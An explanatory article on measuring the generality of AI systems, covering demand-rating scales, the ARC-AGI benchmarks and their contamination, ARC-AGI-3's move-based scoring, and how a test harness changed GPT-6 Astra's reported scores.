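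Demand ratings can also help explain why researchers disagree about whether AI systems can reason. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary written after the study appeared in Nature in 2026, the same model can score above 90% on an undemanding test and below 15% on a demanding one, even though both are described as tests of reasoning.

### Predicting success on unfamiliar questions

If the scales capture what makes questions hard, they should help predict which new questions a model will get right. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because its second ability is too low, and its strength on the third scale doesn't help. When ten scores are added up, by contrast, a strength can make up for any weakness.

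For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a small statistical program to predict the model's chance of success on a question from that question's ratings. They compared this approach with two programs that worked from the question's text, one using a fine-tuned Llama model and the other using numerical summaries of the words.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word summaries |
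|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

A score of 0.75 means that, given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the program assigns a higher chance of success to the one the model got right 75% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and so would using the model's average on a benchmark, since an average gives every question the same chance.

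Microsoft reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. The closest figure in the preprint is 0.88 for GPT-4o, which is the same kind of score as those in the table and comes from familiar tasks. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the figure was 0.83.

The demand ratings clearly hold up best on unfamiliar material, which is what matters for generality. But the predictions were worse for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, with scores falling from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks. One likely reason is that the set had too few hard questions to find the limits of o1, which answered 84% of all the questions correctly. The scales have no upper end, and Zhou and colleagues propose adding harder questions and a second set of scales for levels 5 to 10. They also say the method needs extending to pictures, robots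 and agents, since the first version covers only text.

### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

An ability profile describes what a system can do now. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, AI researcher François Chollet argued that general intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how well it does a particular task. Two systems might both win 90% of their games at a new card game, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20 million. The first would be much more likely to do well at the next unfamiliar game.

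Chollet released ARC-AGI-1, a test based on this idea, with the paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles need no language or outside knowledge, only basic notions such as objects and simple geometry. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which Chollet co-wrote, people take about 30 seconds per puzzle. The program that won a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written rules. The best contest entry of 2024 reached 53.5%, and OpenAI's reasoning models also did well around that time.

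ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes. It kept the same format, which turned out to be a weakness. A developer can have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the correct solutions, perhaps millions of times. Even if the test puzzles stay secret, the model has trained on so many similar ones that it hardly has to adapt.

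The foundation believes that this happened to both versions, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence includes a test of Google's Gemini 3. The prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC-AGI, yet the model's written reasoning called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. This is strong evidence that the training data included ARC-AGI material, but it doesn't show how much that material raised the model's score.

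### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. A player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, but nobody explains what these actions do or how to win. The player has to explore, work out the rules, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

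To keep the games unfamiliar, the designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs, which would suggest that the games were too similar. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for tests that the organisers run, and 55 private games for competitions.

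Scores depend on how many moves a system makes compared with people playing for the first time. According to *Schema* (2026), a paper about a system that learns unknown environments, later levels count for more and the penalty for extra moves is quadratic. A system that needs twice as many moves as a person to finish a level would therefore get about a quarter of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many would get about 1%. A system could score below 1% by failing nearly every level or by finishing them all using far more moves than a person would, but the leading models of March 2026 seem mostly to have failed the levels.

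The score counts only moves. A system can think for any length of time between them, and the score doesn't reflect how much it practised during training. This makes comparison with people straightforward but leaves out part of Chollet's idea. A model that had trained on millions of similar games and then needed few moves in a new one would score highly without being an efficient learner.

### Two harnesses and two scores

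OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) objected to the official test software. OpenAI couldn't understand why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had helped to solve open problems in mathematics, did so badly at these games. OpenAI then let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

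ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the Standard harness as carrying forward notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. The results for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

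| Harness | Reasoning setting | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Maximum | 62.7% | About $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | High | 99.9% | About $19,000 |
| Provider Adapter | None | 96.7% | – |

The model scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning setting at "none" than in the Standard harness at full effort. Changing the software evidently mattered far more in these games than how long the model thought before each move.

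There is a reasonable case for each score. People remember what they did a minute ago when they play a game, so a model that has to rely on its own notes is at a disadvantage that has little to do with learning. Customers can also use a system with its memory features on. But only a common harness allows a fair comparison of models from different developers. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

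The model and its memory software achieved the higher score together. *A Definition of AGI* would count keeping earlier reasoning as a workaround for missing long-term memory. The workaround works very well for a game that people can finish in about 20 minutes, but this success is little evidence that the system could learn a job over several weeks.

ARC Prize also reports that Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This presumably refers to the Provider Adapter, since a system that did so well could hardly score as low as 62.7%. ARC Prize describes Astra turning the games into short sets of logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of them. That looks like real learning within each game, although a model might have picked up the habit from training on similar games.

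### How tests of adaptability age

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for about five years. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to nearly the maximum in about six months, at least with the Provider Adapter. OpenAI says that Astra has reached the limit of what the test can measure. Tests of adaptability evidently saturate as other tests do, and ARC-AGI-3 did so much faster than MMLU.

The low starting point was partly deliberate. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the previous year's contest, says every version is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". Designers who look for tasks that current models fail, as with Humanity's Last Exam, will get low scores at first, and those scores can rise quickly once developers work on those weaknesses.

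Scores may have risen because models became much better at learning in unfamiliar settings, or because developers trained them on so many small games that ARC-AGI-3 was no longer unfamiliar. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation favours the first explanation, at least for Astra. In a statement that OpenAI published, he called its performance a "meaningful step change" in how efficiently a model learns new environments. The secret games and the checks for novelty support his view. But the foundation's account of the earlier versions shows that secrecy isn't enough when developers can train models on similar tasks, and outsiders can't inspect Astra's training data. Testing the same model, before any further training, on a new set of games with a different format would provide much better evidence.

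The foundation expects to keep replacing its tests because it wants to measure whatever gap remains between AI systems and people. This keeps the test relevant but makes it worse for tracking progress over many years, since 60% on one version can't be directly compared with 60% on the next. Common demand scales could in principle connect the versions by showing how much harder each one is and in what way, but they would first have to cover games as well as written questions.
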